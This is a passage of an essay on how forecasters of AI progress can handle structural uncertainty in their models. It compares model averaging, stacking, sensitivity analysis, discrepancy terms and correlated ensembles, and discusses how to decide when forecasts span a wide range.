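The Challenger data could discredit the equation that fitted badly but did little to separate the five that fitted well. AI forecasters mostly face the second problem, choosing among models that all fit well. In the invented example, suppose the two curves start with equal weights and their parameters stay fixed. The three scores then raise the line's weight to 54% if random noise in the benchmark has a standard deviation of 3 points, and to 78% if it has a standard deviation of 1 point. Three scores can't establish how noisy the benchmark is,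 so much of the weight depends on an assumption about measurement noise.

Yao and colleagues describe two further problems. The first is that the weights are sensitive to how widely a forecaster spreads belief over a parameter before seeing the data. If an estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1, widening the initial distribution's scale from 10 to 100 hardly affects the estimate but divides the structure's weight by about ten. The second, more serious problem is that the method assumes one structure on the list is true. If none is, the weight still moves towards the one structure that is closest to the truth on the kind of data observed as more data accumulate. Someone forecasting AI progress could therefore become nearly certain of the curve that best describes short tasks, and use it to forecast year-long ones.

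Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead, which chooses weights by how well the mixture predicts. The forecaster fits each model with one observation left out, records the probability it gives to that observation, and repeats this for every observation. The weights are the ones that maximise

(1/n) Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) ),

where yᵢ is the observation left out, y₋ᵢ is the rest of the data and Mₖ is a model. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. They don't say how likely each model is to be true, and they can stay spread over several models however much data arrives, which makes stacking the better choice when nobody believes that any of the models is exactly right.

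Scoring a combined forecast on held-out results doesn't help choose the weights when the models make the same predictions. If two curves give the same probability to every held-out result, every pair of weights earns the same score. The four growth curves fitted to METR's data give nearly the same probabilities, so small chance variations in the data would largely determine their weights.

Leaving out one result at a time also tests whether a model can fill gaps in the past. Draper describes a test closer to forecasting, called retrospective calibration. The forecaster treats some past date as the present, predicts what came next, and adjusts the weights until the predicted ranges contain the outcomes about as often as they should. AI forecasters need this test but have little history to use for it. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, which is long enough to test one five-year forecast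 but not a second that covers a separate period.

### Structure as an input, and error as a term

Global sensitivity analysis, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues did much to develop, varies all of a model's inputs together and asks how much of the variance each one explains. A forecaster can include structure by adding an input that acts as a switch between the curves. The share that input Xᵢ explains by itself is

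Sᵢ = Var(E[T | Xᵢ]) / Var(T).

In the invented example with equal weights, the switch explains 89% of the variance, compute growth explains 9.5%, and the remaining 1% or so comes from the two acting together. For the switch, this is the same calculation as the audit, but it also ranks structure alongside all the inputs, so a forecaster can see whether to spend the next month on chip prices or on the shape of the curve. Davidson's ranking of his inputs didn't include a switch, so it could not show how much the shape of his curve mattered.

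The ranking is only as reliable as the list of alternatives and the weights on them. A switch between two S-curves that both level off at 100 would make structure look unimportant. Similarly, when the AI 2027 team tested the effect of a benchmark's maximum score, they never tried a value low enough to affect the result.

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a different approach in 2001, for scientists who have one computer model and know that it is imperfect. In a simplified form, they write

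observation = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error,

where η is the model's output for conditions x and parameters θ. The discrepancy term, δ, is the amount by which the model would be wrong even with the best parameter values. The scientist gives δ a flexible distribution and estimates it together with θ from the data. Oakley (2009), in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, presents this and model averaging as separate approaches to structural uncertainty. A discrepancy term doesn't require a second model, which is a real attraction in a field with so few.

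The data inform δ only where there are data. The invented line passes through all three scores, so its estimated discrepancy there is zero, but at 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest system, it is 9.6 points above the logistic curve. A forecaster who wants δ to cover that difference has to specify in advance how fast the error could grow, and the three scores don't help determine that. It can also be hard to tell a wrong parameter from a wrong model, because changing θ can often have much the same effect on the forecast as changing δ.

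The extra 18 months Lifland added to the AI Futures Model's forecast were in effect a discrepancy term with its size chosen by judgement. Unlike a single shift in the median date, writing the term into the equations would at least force a forecaster to say whether the error should grow with distance from the data.

### Ensembles and the problem of copies

Climate scientists rely heavily on ensembles. Research centres run their own models with the same assumed emissions, and the spread of the results shows how much projected warming depends on the way each centre represents things like clouds and oceans. Scientists also run one model many times with different parameter values, which helps them distinguish parameter uncertainty from structural uncertainty.

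An ensemble contains whatever models people happened to build. Each centre is trying to make its best model, and nobody is responsible for covering the unlikely possibilities, so the spread can be too narrow. The centres also borrow ideas and code from each other. If n models have errors of equal size with a correlation of ρ between each pair, averaging them is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. Eight models with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.4.

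AI forecasting has the same problem with far fewer models. Sarma and colleagues say there are few independent models and modellers, and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. But they also say the move towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models is a stronger signal because these methods are independent. That is hard to accept in full, given the shared influences they describe. People who answer surveys and trade in prediction markets also read the same compute-based forecasts, and everyone involved sees the same new AI systems. Agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three independent measurements.

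Copies also distort an average. Suppose a second forecaster publishes a model almost identical to the invented line, and someone averages all three models with equal weights. The line's share, including its copy, rises from a half to two-thirds, and the median for a score of 98 becomes 3.7 years, even though the copy adds no new information. The usual remedy is to group similar models into families and divide the weight between families first. Stacking also avoids the problem, because a copy can only share its original's weight and leaves the best mixture unchanged. Neither remedy detects a mistake that all the families share.

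### If none of the models is right

The most serious objection to averaging over models is that the true structure may not be among them. A model given zero weight before the data arrive still has zero weight afterwards, however well it would have fitted. A forecaster can't include every possible model either, so some judgement about what to leave out is unavoidable. Draper gives the example of ten yes-or-no outcomes in a row. A fully general model of them has 1,023 free parameters, and ten outcomes provide little evidence for choosing between the possibilities.

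A forecaster can reserve some probability for "other", as Cotra did when she gave 10% to requirements above all her anchors. Draper sees the appeal but thinks the problem has no solution, because nobody can say how much probability to give "other" or how to spread it across dates. He advises looking for plausible structures that are likely to give a very different answer, which he calls "staking out the corners in model space". For an AI forecaster who already has three accelerating curves, this would mean adding one that levels off before adding a fourth that accelerates. The list may still omit the true structure, but a short list chosen this way covers a wider range of possibilities.

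Critics also object that the weights are subjective. In the discussion printed with Draper's paper, the statistician David Cox questioned where such prior probabilities come from. Draper answered that statisticians already use judgement when they choose one model, which amounts to giving it a weight of 100% and the rest zero, and that weights only make that judgement explicit. He suggested varying the weights to see whether the conclusions change. In his oil example, quite different weights on the scenarios led to similar conclusions.

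In other cases they won't. Moving the weight on the invented line from 60% to 40% moves the median for a score of 98 from 3.8 years to 5.9. Few people could justify choosing 60% over 40%, so a forecaster should publish the result for each curve alongside the average. Draper recommends this in general so that readers can apply their own weights. Jackson, Thompson and Sharples (2009), in *Accounting for uncertainty in health economic decision models by using model averaging*, say that health economists rarely account for structural uncertainty formally, so even disputed weights would improve on common practice.

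Track records could eventually make the weights depend less on personal judgment. Sarma and colleagues propose forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, giving more weight to participants who do well. They cite an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which machine-learning researchers and skilled generalist forecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers had improved by the second year, while the generalists kept underestimating. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to turn success over 12 months into a weight for a forecast of 2040.

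### Deciding with a wide range

A forecast that runs from 2.7 to 8.1 years, or to never, may seem useless to someone who has to act. Whether it is depends on the costs. Suppose a safety programme takes long enough that it has to start now to be ready if the line is right, and could wait if the logistic curve is right. Starting too early costs 1 unit and being late costs 10. With probability p on the line, starting now is better if

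10p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is above about 9%. People who give the line 20% and 80% disagree completely about the date and should still do the same thing. If being late cost only as much as starting early, they should act differently, and then the weights would be worth arguing about.

In *A Research Agenda for Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1987), Draper, Hodges and colleagues wanted to carry modelling uncertainty through to final decisions so that people could better judge how much to hedge.

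Instead of averaging, some planners write separate scenarios, check how each option performs in every one, and choose an option that does tolerably well in all of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts this way, to build scenarios rather than to pick a single date to plan around. They point out that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as technical staff in government and the ability to evaluate AI systems, from policies that make sense only on some timelines. For example, strict near-term safety rules suit short timelines, while waiting to see what happens to jobs suits longer ones.

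They also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. Two of their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Such evidence would prompt a reassessment but not automatically trigger action, since AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. That caution is sensible, but a government that commits only to reassessing can easily keep postponing the decision.

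Without probabilities, almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the worst scenario is bad enough, and Sarma and colleagues admit that this reasoning can justify nearly unlimited spending. Draper similarly argued against planning for the worst case. He argued that a government with a fixed budget can't afford to assume the worst about every problem it faces, so it needs at least rough probabilities to divide the money. He called it "bogus non-quantification" for a statistician to hand over a chart of conflicting projections and leave the rest to the decision maker's intuition.

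His suggestion falls between the two approaches. Faced in 1987 with widely different projections of AIDS cases, he would have started building hospitals that could later serve another purpose, then looked again in about 1990, when some of the projections would have failed. AI forecasters can use the same method wherever a commitment is reversible and the curves separate early enough. In the invented example, the curves stay together for the first year or two, so a plan to wait for evidence has to allow for that delay.

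### Looking for the assumptions nobody has tested

All of these methods need someone to propose alternative structures. An analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, claimed that hardly anyone was doing this. Its author searched that site and two related forums and found many methods for estimating parameters, including biological anchors, surveys and prediction markets, but only one published structure for a model of catastrophe from AI, Joe Carlsmith's.

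Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps that must all happen. This form affects the answer, even with the same probabilities for each step. Six steps with an 80% chance each give a 26% probability of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all six, but 74% if safety requires all six.

The analysis tested a different assumption, that the order of events doesn't matter. It replaced the chain of steps with a race between three outcomes: people lose control of AI, someone finds a way to make AI reliably safe, or an unrelated disaster comes first. The author took dates from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, kept the probabilities of the steps fixed at their averages, and simulated the race thousands of times. The estimated risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

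In the survey, the median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057 and the median date for a safety solution was 2060, so a model that uses only medians always has the solution arriving too late. But about a fifth of the answers put the solution first, and the race includes those answers.

The author concluded that work on parameters had outpaced work on structure. The example is good evidence that an overlooked assumption can change a result by about a third, although some of the lost risk moved to other disasters. It is weaker evidence that structure gets less attention in general, because that claim rests on one search of a few forums. The author also acknowledges other weaknesses, including ambiguous survey questions and the treatment of safety as something people solve in one step. Since then, critics such as titotal have examined the structure of AI timelines models closely, though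 mostly as volunteers and after the models were published.

Sarma and colleagues want to make that kind of criticism routine. They call for independent researchers to replicate the biological anchors model and others like it, and to build competing models with different structural assumptions. Separate "red teams" would try to construct situations in which a leading forecast fails. Several institutions independent of the AI companies, in universities, government and elsewhere, would do this work, so that it continues if any one of them is lost.

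They concede that on the shortest timelines most of this would come too late. One of their proposals, a public record of the assumptions and parameter choices in each leading model, would be much quicker. It would show where two models share an input, as Davidson's model and GATE do.
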